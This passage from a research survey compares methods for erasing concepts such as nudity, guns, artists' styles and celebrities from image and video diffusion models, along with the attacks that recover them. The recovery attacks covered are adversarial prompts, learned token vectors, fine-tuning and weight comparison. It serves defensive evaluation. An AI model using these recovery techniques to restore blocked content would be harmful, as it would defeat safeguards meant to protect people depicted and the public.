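Freezing heads clearly helps, but the choice of heads makes little difference on ordinary prompts. The stable heads do better on adversarial prompts, though most of that advantage exists before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises the rates by 6 points for the stable heads, 8 for random heads and 10 for the least stable. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for restricting where an erasure can make changes than for the theory about stable heads.

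SHACE also helped when the new subject was a person or a vase instead of a dog. Guns appeared in 4% of pictures, and the rate was the same with two fine-tuning methods that had not been used to choose the heads. Adding the frozen heads to ESD reduced the share of pictures with guns after the dog training from 24% to 10%. All these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.0, so it is unclear whether the method works on joint-attention generators. A developer would also have to rank the heads again for each new generator.

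### Training against simulated fine-tuning

ResAlign rehearses fine-tuning while it erases. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, minimise

$$H(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\bigl[H(\theta') - H(\theta)\bigr].$$

$H$ is lower when the model is worse at predicting noise on pictures of the concept, and $R$ measures how far the model has moved from the original on harmless prompts. $\theta'$ are the parameters the model would have after a round of simulated fine-tuning, so the last term penalises any ability that would come back. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three aims.

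Tracking how $\theta$ affects every step of the simulated fine-tuning would take too much memory. Li and colleagues therefore treat $\theta'$ as the solution to a simpler problem:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\phi) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert^2 .$$

This finds parameters that fit the new data while staying close to the starting point, and $\gamma$ controls how far they can move. The calculation then needs only the final parameters. During erasure, the method varies the data and the type of fine-tuning so that the model becomes resistant to more than one kind.

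The researchers tested the method on sexual content, using two collections of harmless pictures for fine-tuning. The table shows the share of generated pictures that a detector flagged, which was 36.0% for the unedited model.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After the first collection | After the second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
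| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

Most of the benefit came from varying the data used in the simulated fine-tuning. Without any simulation, the rate after the first collection was 22.7%. Simulating fine-tuning with a fixed set-up reduced it only to 18.3%. Varying the data reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the fine-tuning method as well reduced it to 1.9%.

ResAlign also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL and two community models, but these tests covered only sexual content and did not include a joint-attention generator. In the dog experiment, ResAlign remained effective for nudity but less so for guns. Adversarial prompts brought guns back in 36% of cases before the further training and 56% afterwards.

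Neither SHACE nor ResAlign can guarantee that a model will resist training on the erased concept itself. When Li and colleagues mixed unsafe pictures into the harmless training pictures, all the methods failed more often as the unsafe share grew, although ResAlign failed less than the others. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) aims to prevent this kind of relearning. Li and colleagues suspect that complete resistance may be impossible, because someone can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new. *Erased or Dormant?* describes a potential paradox, since the methods that let people teach a generator what their own dog looks like also let them restore an erased concept.

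## Whether thorough erasure can spare the rest of the model

Researchers who work on erasure argue that most of the methods that failed to prevent recovery had trained the model to respond differently to a concept's name. That would explain why other inputs could bring the concept back. If so, training with pictures, or with far more of the ways to ask for a concept, might solve the problem. But a more thorough edit may also do more damage to similar concepts.

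### Training on edited pictures

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team that developed TINA+, pairs each picture of the concept with an edited copy that lacks it. For Van Gogh's style, the copy is a realistic rendering of the same scene. For a celebrity, it shows a different face in the same pose and setting.

Let $z_s$ be the latent of the source picture and $z_r$ the latent of its edited copy. The method adds noise $\epsilon$ to the source, as in ordinary training, but then asks the denoiser for the prediction that would lead to the copy:

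$$\epsilon^{*} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_r}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} = \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;(z_s - z_r).$$

Ordinary training would use $\epsilon$ alone. The extra term makes the model treat the difference between the two pictures, such as Van Gogh's brushwork, as noise to be cleaned away. The full objective is

$$\lambda_c\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon^{*}\rVert^2 + \lambda_u\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \epsilon^{*}\rVert^2 + \lambda_r\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{r},t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t^{r},t,c')\rVert^2 .$$

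The first term applies the target when the model receives the picture's prompt, and the second applies it when the prompt is empty. The third term keeps the model's predictions for the noisy edited copies, $z_t^r$, close to the original model's. In this term, $c'$ is either the picture's prompt or the empty prompt, chosen at random.

The researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran seven recovery tests. Five used prompts, one used a learned token vector, and the last was TINA+, which uses starting noise and no text. The table shows how often a classifier found the concept in four of the settings:

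| Concept and input | Original model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ordinary prompt | 76% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Van Gogh, optimised prompt | 96% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Van Gogh, learned vector | 60% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Van Gogh, TINA+ | 76% | 60% | 46% | 0% |
| Celebrity, ordinary prompt | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Celebrity, optimised prompt | 100% | 98% | 0% | 8% |
| Celebrity, learned vector | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
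| Celebrity, TINA+ | 100% | 96% | 94% | 6% |

These are by far the best results against TINA+ so far. The tests on Van Gogh's style seem to have used about 50 cases each, so even with a score of zero, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

Further experiments support the researchers' diagnosis of what earlier methods missed. When they trained with the prompt alone, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases. Training with the empty prompt alone reduced this to 2%. The choice of parameters also mattered, since the rate was 46% when they used the full objective but trained only the keys and values of cross-attention, the parts that UCE edits.

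The result for sexual images depends on the counting rule. Xiang and colleagues thought that the usual detector, NudeNet, raised too many false alarms, so they built a stricter rule that counts only recognisable anatomy. By that rule, no test succeeded in more than 0.1% of cases, whereas NudeNet alone gave 19.5% for TINA+ and 30.5% for an optimised prompt. The example pictures support their concern about false alarms, since they include armour and puppets. But the stricter rule missed 4 of the 19 real cases in the set used to tune it, and it counts a blurred body as successful erasure. The true rate is probably closer to the lower figures, though not necessarily zero.

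On ordinary captions, the model with Van Gogh erased had an FID of 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original. Xiang and colleagues did not measure the effect on other painters' styles. The edited copies are realistic pictures, so the third term of the objective helps preserve realism, but no term is designed to preserve the styles of other painters such as Monet.

### Covering more ways to ask

TICoE, from Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, keeps ESD's reversed-guidance target but changes what the model receives during training. A language model writes varied prompts for the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At each step, the method blends their vectors $e_i$ at random:

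$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the blend stays among real descriptions of churches. The method also supplies a noisy picture of a church, combined with features computed at several scales, which should help the model tell a church from things that only share its outline.

After erasure with TICoE, two kinds of optimised prompt recovered churches in 5% and 10% of cases, compared with 76% and 88% for ESD. Sexual images were much harder for TICoE to suppress, and the prompts recovered them in 42% and 40% of cases.

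Its most striking result concerns related concepts. The table shows what happened after each method erased the tench, a freshwater fish:

| Method | Tench recovered by an optimised prompt | Goldfish still drawn | Whale still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not given | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| ESD | 64% | 75.9% | 75.6% |
| UCE | 20% | 59.6% | 75.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 18% | 48.2% | 60.0% |
| TICoE | 14% | 96.3% | 95.5% |

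Co-Erasing also trains on pictures, and it lost half the goldfish pictures, so training on pictures does not by itself protect similar concepts. It can make the damage worse if the model learns to avoid anything fish-shaped. TICoE's percentages suggest about 54 test pictures of goldfish, so it may have lost only one. TICoE's good result also depends on its settings. In a test on another concept, halving the weight of the visual features reduced the preservation score from 92.1% to 71.4%, and doubling it gave 79.4%.

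Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) use no pictures for erasure in *Unlearn in Context*. They argue that a name is too narrow a target because a concept occupies a whole region of the space of text vectors. When they added moderate noise to the vector for "church", a classifier still ranked "church" among its top five labels for 91% of the generated pictures.

Their method, diversified unlearning, is an addition to existing methods. It places the concept $c_e$ and its anchor $c_a$ in the same context $k$ and minimises

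$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,\tau(k + c_e)) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\tau(k + c_a))\rVert^2 ,$$

plus whatever preservation term the existing method has. "A cat asleep on a sofa" might become "an animal asleep on a sofa". The sofa is on both sides, so the model has no reason to unlearn sofas.

A comparison on five erased objects shows that the pairing matters more than the variety:

| Method | Erasure succeeded | Other objects preserved |
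|---|---|---|
| ESD | 89.1% | 47.0% |
| ESD with varied prompts, context not shared | 98.7% | 35.0% |
| ESD with shared contexts | 95.4% | 73.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 45.9% |
| AdvUnlearn with shared contexts | 98.8% | 73.2% |

The recovery results are less consistent. After erasing ten celebrities, Pham and colleagues repeated the test in which extra noise is added during generation, and had a model score each picture's resemblance to the celebrity from 0 to 100. Shared contexts reduced the average resemblance score from 39.6 to 14.9 for AP, a method that tries to protect the concepts most at risk from an edit, but only from 33.0 to 29.8 for AGE, another method of the same kind. Optimised prompts for sexual images succeeded against AP in 46% to 54% of cases without shared contexts, and in 39% to 41% with them.

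After the ten celebrities were erased, the score for subjects that should have been preserved rose from 15.0 to 51.2 for AP but fell from 31.4 to 24.4 for UCE.

### Why erasing one dog breed harms others

A golden retriever and a Labrador have nearly everything in common except the coat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model describes the golden retriever as (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the Labrador as (0.8, 0, 0.6). The first entry is what the breeds share, and the others are what sets each apart. Removing the whole golden retriever direction from the Labrador leaves

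$$(0.8,\,0,\,0.6) - 0.64\,(0.8,\,0.6,\,0) = (0.29,\,-0.38,\,0.6),$$

so the Labrador loses almost two-thirds of the part that makes it a retriever. A developer could remove only the second entry instead. That spares the Labrador completely, but the model can still draw everything about a golden retriever except its coat, and a description of the coat might supply the rest.

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, call this the problem of adjacency. Their method, FADE, finds the concepts whose pictures are most similar to the target's and penalises any change to the model's predictions for them. CePU, the method in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), preserved related concepts slightly better. After it erased German shepherds, a classifier recognised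 them in 0% of pictures but still recognised five related breeds in 77.8%, compared with 75.3% for FADE. Pictures of those breeds also stayed closer to the original model's, with a perceptual distance of 0.057, compared with 0.079 for FADE.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tried to prove that some damage is unavoidable. They look at the activity that prompts for a concept cause in one cross-attention layer, and let $\kappa$ be the share of that region which other concepts also occupy. To bring the chance of drawing the concept down to $\varepsilon$ for every prompt, an edit has to move this activity by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the chance can change as the activity changes. Where the regions overlap, the other concepts move too. The average change $\gamma$ to other concepts' activity therefore satisfies

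$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ at 0.89 for dogs, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an invented value of $L = 2$, the bound is 0.40 for dogs and 0.12 for castles.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title implies. It sets a minimum on how much the activity in one layer must change, but that change may not make the pictures worse. Averaging over the image also discards detail, so two breeds that overlap in this layer may be easy to separate in another. TICoE's goldfish results are consistent with the bound because it applies only to erasure that holds for every prompt, and optimised prompts still recovered some tench.

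The measurements nevertheless follow the predicted pattern. Of thirteen methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, none both erased concepts thoroughly and preserved similar ones well. STEREO had a preservation score of 32.0 after erasing castles but only 1.8 after erasing dogs. SEOT, which acts during generation, averaged 85.1 on preservation, but prompts that never named the erased concept, such as "A jockey at the racetrack" for horses, still produced it in 24.5% of cases.

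The overlap between concepts doesn't have to come from the text encoder. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap in the T5 vectors that FLUX receives, yet erasing a concept from FLUX still did extra damage to similar concepts.

### Measured side effects

General quality scores can hide this damage. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods, including its own, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured related and unrelated concepts separately. The table gives averages for two celebrities and two cartoon characters. The original model's accuracy was 89%.

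| Method | Erasure succeeded | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 99% | 17% | 22% |
| ESD-x | 98% | 23% | 55% |
| UCE | 92% | 57% | 67% |
| Concept Ablation | 97% | 59% | 87% |
| EraseDiff | 52% | 78% | 88% |
| TILDE | 99% | 64% | 87% |

Concept Ablation appears to leave unrelated concepts almost unharmed, but it lost about a third of the related ones. FID or CLIP scores on everyday captions could easily fail to show a loss like that. Farashah and colleagues gave this kind of evidence for TEA, and it is the only kind available for VisualErase.

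TILDE makes a picture less likely only if its resemblance to the erased concept exceeds a threshold. When George and colleagues removed the threshold while erasing Pikachu, accuracy on related characters fell from 76% to 8%. Their main results include no tests of whether an erased concept can be recovered, so it is unclear how thoroughly TILDE erases a concept with the threshold in place.

Erasing a concept does not always erase its subtypes, and it can affect related concepts that are not its subtypes. According to *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "car" can leave "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" affects "red bus".

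Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, measured resistance and damage together. Their method, PPAA, pushes the concept away from its old position but limits how far it may drift from a general anchor. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how much pictures from ordinary captions changed:

| Method | Recovered by an optimised prompt | Recovered by a learned vector | Change in ordinary pictures (lower is better) |
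|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.1 |
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.9 |
| PPAA | 83% | 20% | 1.4 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.4 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.5 |

STEREO's resistance comes with heavy damage to the rest of the model, as it did in Lu and colleagues' comparison. But the trade-off is not fixed, since DUO, which trains on preferences between pictures, resisted both tests better than ESD and did less damage. A badly chosen edit can be both weak and harmful, so methods can still improve before they reach any unavoidable limit.

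### What the changed weights give away

In October 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that someone who has both the original and the edited parameters can usually work out which concept the developer erased. Their method, TRACER, compares the two sets of parameters without generating any pictures. It subtracts one set from the other, finds the input directions that the changes respond to most strongly, and looks for the words whose vectors best account for those directions.

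UCE shows why this can work. When it erases a single concept $c$, the change to each matrix responds to only one direction in the input, $N^{-1}c$, which is computed from the concept and the matrix $N$ that UCE's formula inverts.

TRACER also worked on methods that have no such formula. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified every erased object, and no others, for nearly all the models tested. These models were produced by twelve erasure methods, including ESD, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, and some had up to 20 objects erased. TRACER did about as well on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

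An edit can change the weights narrowly and still have wide effects on the pictures. Even when the change is spread over many layers, it can respond mainly to the erased concept. TRACER still found 84% to 95% of the concepts in sets of five when it used only one changed matrix from each group, so many matrices carry much the same trace. Deng and colleagues also tried to identify the erased concepts by comparing pictures from before and after the edit. For ESD, this found 82% of single concepts but only 16% of the concepts in sets of five, partly because other concepts had changed as well.

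TRACER does not restore an erased concept, and anyone who has the original parameters can already generate it. The risk is to privacy, because if a developer erases a few private individuals from a model at their request, the edited model may reveal who they are.

### Removal or more blocked routes

TICoE and diversified unlearning mostly block more of the ways that text can produce the concept. Both still train the model to respond differently to a prompt, and neither directly changes what it does without one. Pham and colleagues suggest that shared contexts lead to genuine removal, but optimised prompts succeed in about 40% of cases for AP, which is evidence against that as a general claim.

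VisualErase can more plausibly be called removal, because it changes the denoiser's behaviour even when there is no prompt. But its objective doesn't require the model to lose its internal representation of Van Gogh's style. The target $\epsilon^{*}$ depends on the difference between the painting and its realistic copy, so the denoiser has to detect the brushwork in a noisy latent to remove it. A model could do this well by keeping its representation of the style and using it to avoid producing that style.

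TINA+ cannot show whether VisualErase removed the concept or suppresses it, because the test gives the model an empty prompt and noise derived from a picture of the concept, and the second term of the objective trains the model to handle similar inputs. The missing comparison with a model that never learned the concept would also help. If that model scored well above zero, VisualErase's score of zero would suggest active suppression rather than absence of the concept.

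The main results for the three methods also leave out several tests that earlier edits failed:

| Method | Recovery tests reported | Important tests still missing |
|---|---|---|
| VisualErase | Prompts, learned vectors, starting noise | Partly finished pictures, inpainting, added activity, retraining |
| TICoE | Optimised prompts | Learned vectors, starting noise, retraining |
| Diversified unlearning | Optimised prompts, descriptions, added noise | Learned vectors, starting noise, retraining |

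The results for VisualErase and TICoE come only from versions of Stable Diffusion with cross-attention, so nobody knows how either would work with joint attention. For VisualErase, retraining on an unrelated subject, such as the dog in *Erased but Recoverable*, would be especially informative.

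## Whether the same limits hold for video generators

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from still images. Video generators also combine a text encoder with a denoiser, but the denoiser works on all the frames of a clip together. Wan2.1, an open-weight model from Alibaba, compresses an 81-frame clip into a latent with 21 positions in time, and every part of that latent can attend to every other part. This keeps objects consistent across frames, but it also means a partly erased object can reappear in more places.

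A concept in a video also changes over time. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unwanted object forms gradually during denoising and occupies different areas in different frames. Some concepts, such as jumping, are movements, which a single frame may not show.

### Objects that return in the middle of a clip

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE* (unrelated to the image method of the same name), found clips in which an erased object is absent from most frames but returns in a few. A parachute returns in one example and a dog in another. The two examples come from different erasure methods, both of which suppress the concept equally in every frame.

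Tests that average over a clip can miss this. If $s_f$ is a classifier's confidence that frame $f$ shows the concept, and the clip has $F$ frames, Li and colleagues define the reactivation gap as

$$\max_f s_f - \frac{1}{F}\sum_f s_f .$$

Suppose a parachute is unmistakable in 4 of 81 frames and absent from the rest. The average across frames is 4.9% and the peak is 100%, a gap of 95 percentage points.

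Suppressing a concept equally in every frame can still leave it visible in some, because the concept is stronger in some frames than in others. An edit that is just strong enough for most frames will be too weak for a few. Training on the average error doesn't fix the problem, because many clean frames can offset one in which the concept remains.

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, had already looked for concepts that return over the course of a video. In CogVideoX-2B, another open-weight model, parachutes appeared intermittently after two methods that steer generation without changing the weights. After T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the denoiser, the parachute score stayed near zero throughout. The researchers describe a gradual rise in sexual content across frames, but with one of the steering methods the average score varied by only about 0.01 around a mean of 0.26. They suggest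 that attention between frames carries traces of the concept forward, but they did not test that cause in isolation.

### Adjusting the edit for each frame

FADE has two stages. The first extends UCE, the method that recalculates attention keys and values, by averaging each concept's vector over several phrases that describe it in motion. This stage leaves the concepts largely visible. The second trains a small adapter for each concept, which changes a layer's output for input $x$ by

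$$B_0 D_0 x + B_1\bigl(\phi(f,t) \odot D_1 x\bigr).$$

The first term is the same for every frame. In the second, a tiny network $\phi$ sets the strength according to the frame's position $f$ and the denoising step $t$. The training objective includes an extra penalty for the three frames with the largest errors, so a few bad frames raise the loss even when the rest are clean. During generation, a router compares the prompt with the names of the erased concepts and switches on the matching adapters.

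Li and colleagues erased 16 concepts from the smallest Wan2.1 model and tested nine kinds of object. They measured FVD, the video counterpart of FID, on unrelated prompts.

| Method | Designed for | Average presence of the erased objects | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 77.8% | 147.3 |
| UCE | images | 71.6% | 181.2 |
| ESD-x | images | 66.4% | 220.7 |
| T2VUnlearning | video | 65.7% | 215.8 |
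| ESD-u | images | 63.5% | 253.9 |
| Refusal vector | video | 60.1% | 184.9 |
| MACE | images | 54.0% | 210.1 |
| SAFREE | images and video | 52.6% | 213.1 |
| VideoEraser | video | 15.5% | 203.4 |
| FADE | video | 4.9% | 158.8 |

The image methods worked poorly on video generators. MACE, the best of the four, removed less than a third of the objects' presence. Of the methods designed for video, SAFREE and VideoEraser steer generation, while the refusal vector directly changes the weights. Earlier studies had tested these methods on one concept or category at a time, so erasing many at once may put them at a disadvantage.

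When Li and colleagues removed the frame control from FADE, the average presence hardly changed (from 4.9% to 4.2%), but the reactivation gap rose from 2.7 to 8.5 points. The average peak therefore rose from about 7.6% to 12.7%. This is good evidence that a clip-level average can hide returning objects. But the researchers measured the gap only for versions of FADE, so it is unclear how often objects return after other methods.

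FADE also worked on CogVideoX-2B, Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5 and a larger Wan2.1 model. Across all four models, it reduced the presence of five objects by 87% to 94%. But it offers little protection for an open-weight release, because the adapters are separate modules and the later denoising steps blend in the original attention matrices, which the developer would also have to publish.

### Keeping the rest of the scene

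A small change early in denoising can alter the whole clip, so an edit may remove a garbage truck and also replace the street. CleanVideo tries to prevent this by deciding where, when and whether to act. It leaves the denoiser's weights alone and adds modules that change its internal activity $h$:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}\bigl(g \odot (Ah + b - Rh)\bigr).$$

$R$ picks out a few directions, and $Ah+b$ is a learned replacement for the activity along them. The gate $g$ is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first depends mainly on the unfinished video, the second on the denoising step and the third on the prompt. If the first two are 0.9 and the third is 0.1, the gate is about 0.08 and the scene barely changes.

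Liao and colleagues report that CleanVideo outperformed earlier methods on three models and resisted recovery attacks better, as long as the "protected pipeline remains intact". Removing the modules restores the original model.

Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*, instead fine-tune HunyuanVideo with a LoRA addition, which a developer could merge into the weights. They pair each concept with a replacement, such as a German shepherd for an English springer. In every frame, the method finds the position that responds most strongly to the concept's name and expands it to positions with similar activity. This gives a mask $M$. If $H_0(c)$ and $H_0(c')$ are the original model's activity for the concept and the replacement, the training target is

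$$H_0(c) + \alpha M \odot \bigl(H_0(c') - H_0(c)\bigr).$$

A second objective keeps the attention values outside the mask close to their originals.

The two objectives pull against each other. On one set of prompts for sexual content, similarity to the original clip was measured on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Training | Unsafe clips | Similarity to the original clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | not applicable |
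| ESD | 4% | 0.24 |
| FOMO, erasure only | 4% | 0.54 |
| FOMO, preserving the area outside the mask | 26% | 0.68 |
| FOMO, preserving the whole frame | 44% | 0.69 |

The erasure objective alone matched ESD and kept far more of the scene. Protecting the surroundings then raised the failure rate from 4% to 26%, a large increase for a modest gain in similarity. ESD's strong result shows that image methods can work on video, although ESD lost most of the original scene.

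### Erasing a movement

To erase kicking from a video of someone kicking a door, an edit has to remove the kick without changing the person, the door or the camera movement. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, looked for a part of Wan2.1 where this might be possible.

The researchers first set the verb's text vectors to zero in every cross-attention layer. A video-recognition model then scored how well the clips matched the movement. The score fell by 1.53 for pushing and 0.72 for kicking, but rose slightly for punching. So the text pathway carries information about particular movements, but the amount varies between them.

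Next, the researchers changed the signal that marks each frame's position in time. Wan2.1 encodes this position as a rotation by an angle $\theta$, which they replaced with $\kappa\theta$. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gave every frame the same position in time. The clips became almost static, and even the camera stopped moving. All movement depends on this signal, so changing it can't erase just one kind of movement.

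Zeroing the verb's vectors is much like deleting the verb from the prompt, so these experiments show where a request for a movement enters the model, but not where the model stores what a kick looks like.

Liu and Zhang also trained the cross-attention layers with ESD's objective. The training error fell by about 97%, but the movement score fell for only three of six movements. They suspect that a small signal survives training and that guidance amplifies it at every step.

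Their own method, MUTE, acts during generation. At each step it compares the denoiser's prediction $v$ for the full prompt with its prediction when an average vector replaces the verb's. If $d$ is the difference, the corrected prediction is

$$v' = v - \alpha M \odot d ,$$

where $M$ is largest where the verb has the most effect. Over 20 movements, MUTE lowered the score by 1.24 on average, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser and 0.33 for ESD. In a blind comparison with VideoEraser, 17 volunteers chose MUTE as the better at suppressing the movement in 58% of judgments and VideoEraser in 12%.

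Some of the drop in the score may have little to do with the movement. In a test on five movements, subtracting a random direction of the same size lowered the score by 1.19, compared with 1.84 for the real direction. The evidence that MUTE preserves the scene comes more from example clips than from measurements, since structural similarity to the original averaged only 0.31 out of 1. MUTE also does nothing if the prompt describes the movement without using the listed verb.

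To remove a movement, FOMO instead edits only the attention heads whose output differs most between frames, on the assumption that these respond more to movement than to appearance. On HunyuanVideo, this reduced the average share of clips showing the target movement from 96.7% to 12.5% across running, walking, jumping, dancing, fighting and sticking out the tongue. Running was harder to remove than fighting and still appeared in 20% of clips. The individual rates suggest only about 20 clips per movement. Rudnik and colleagues measured an average scene similarity of 0.70. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results do not show which method is better.

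### Which layer to edit

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* that the right layer for erasing a concept depends on the concept. Their method, CLEAR, uses a sparse autoencoder to separate features specific to the concept from those it shares with other prompts. It searches for the layer where the two are easiest to tell apart and subtracts the concept-specific features there. The layers are in the T5 text encoder, so the study does not show where the denoiser represents a concept.

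On Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR reduced the share of frames showing ten kinds of object from 61.8% to 12.8%, while T2VUnlearning reduced it to 24.5%. The choice of layer mattered. Parachutes appeared in 18.4% of frames when CLEAR edited the layer it had selected, and in 27.0% when the layer was chosen without considering how separable the concept was.

The idea of one best layer per concept has less support. For the English springer, CLEAR selected layer 2, which left the dog in 4.8% of frames, while layer 12, found by manual search, left it in none. For sexual content, most of the earlier layers erased more than the later ones but made the videos match their prompts much less well, so the best layer depends partly on how much of that mismatch a developer will accept. The same layer also gave rates of 10.9% and 32.9% in two experiments, so the layer alone does not determine the result.

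### Recovering concepts with the weights fixed

PROBE tests whether an erased concept is still available by learning new token vectors from clips that the original model made. The edited model's weights stay fixed. The table shows how often a classifier or detector found the concept before and after the recovery test:

| Method | Objects, CogVideoX-2B | Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | Nudity, CogVideoX-5B | Nudity, Wan2.2-5B |
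|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| Negative prompt | 25.0% → 35.0% | 42.8% → 56.2% | 47.1% → 61.8% | 56.1% → 65.3% |
| SAFREE | 14.5% → 19.5% | 35.2% → 56.2% | 38.5% → 58.3% | 45.8% → 51.7% |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.4% → 10.3% | 19.6% → 28.9% | 11.1% → 12.4% | 18.6% → 31.3% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that every method they tested suppresses concepts without removing them. Negative prompts and SAFREE could not have removed concepts, because neither changes the model's weights. For these two methods, the test shows only that a learned vector can bypass the steering. Only the T2VUnlearning results are informative about removal, and they are mixed.

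Recovery of sexual content was substantial on two of the three models. For objects, the average measured by the classifier rose by only three points, while human judges' average rating of how clearly the objects appeared fell from 0.70 to 0.52 after the attempted recovery. Human ratings for celebrities also fell. The search recovered nothing when it began from a random vector.

These recovery rates are much lower than those for images, where learned vectors brought back most of the objects erased with UCE. Fine-tuning may remove more from a video model, or the search may work less well on video. A failed search is consistent with either explanation, and the two studies also used different erasure methods.

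### From open models to commercial services

Researchers have repeated only the simpler recovery tests on video:

| Recovery test | Result on video |
|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | Four sets produced sexual content in 7% to 32% of cases after FADE |
| Learned token vectors | Partial recovery after T2VUnlearning, as measured by detectors |
| Starting noise calculated from a clip | Not in the main experiments |
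| Activity copied from the original model | Not in the main experiments |
| Further training on an unrelated subject | Not in the main experiments |

The last three rows cover the studies of FADE, FOMO, MUTE, CLEAR and PROBE. None of the five includes a comparison model that never learned the concept, so they share the main gap in the image research. Fine-tuning is probably the most important missing test, since people also adapt open video models to new subjects and styles.

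All six video studies used open-weight models, most with between 1.3 and 5 billion parameters, and their results make it hard to predict what happens in larger models. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, FADE left slightly more of the erased objects than on the smallest version (7.2% compared with 5.1%) and did more damage to other videos. But T2VUnlearning resisted PROBE better on the larger CogVideoX model than on the smaller one.

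The results apply most directly to companies that run or adapt these open models. Outsiders cannot learn vectors for commercial models such as Sora 2, or compare them before and after an edit, because their weights aren't published. OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on the assumption that the model could make forbidden videos, so any remaining ability to make them would be unsurprising.

Returning objects matter to such a service in another way, because its output check has to catch them. Suppose that a check recognises a blocked character perfectly but examines only 8 randomly chosen frames of an 81-frame clip. If the character appears in 4 frames, the check misses it with probability

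$$\binom{77}{8} \Big/ \binom{81}{8} \approx 0.65 .$$

Examining every frame would close this gap, at about ten times the cost.
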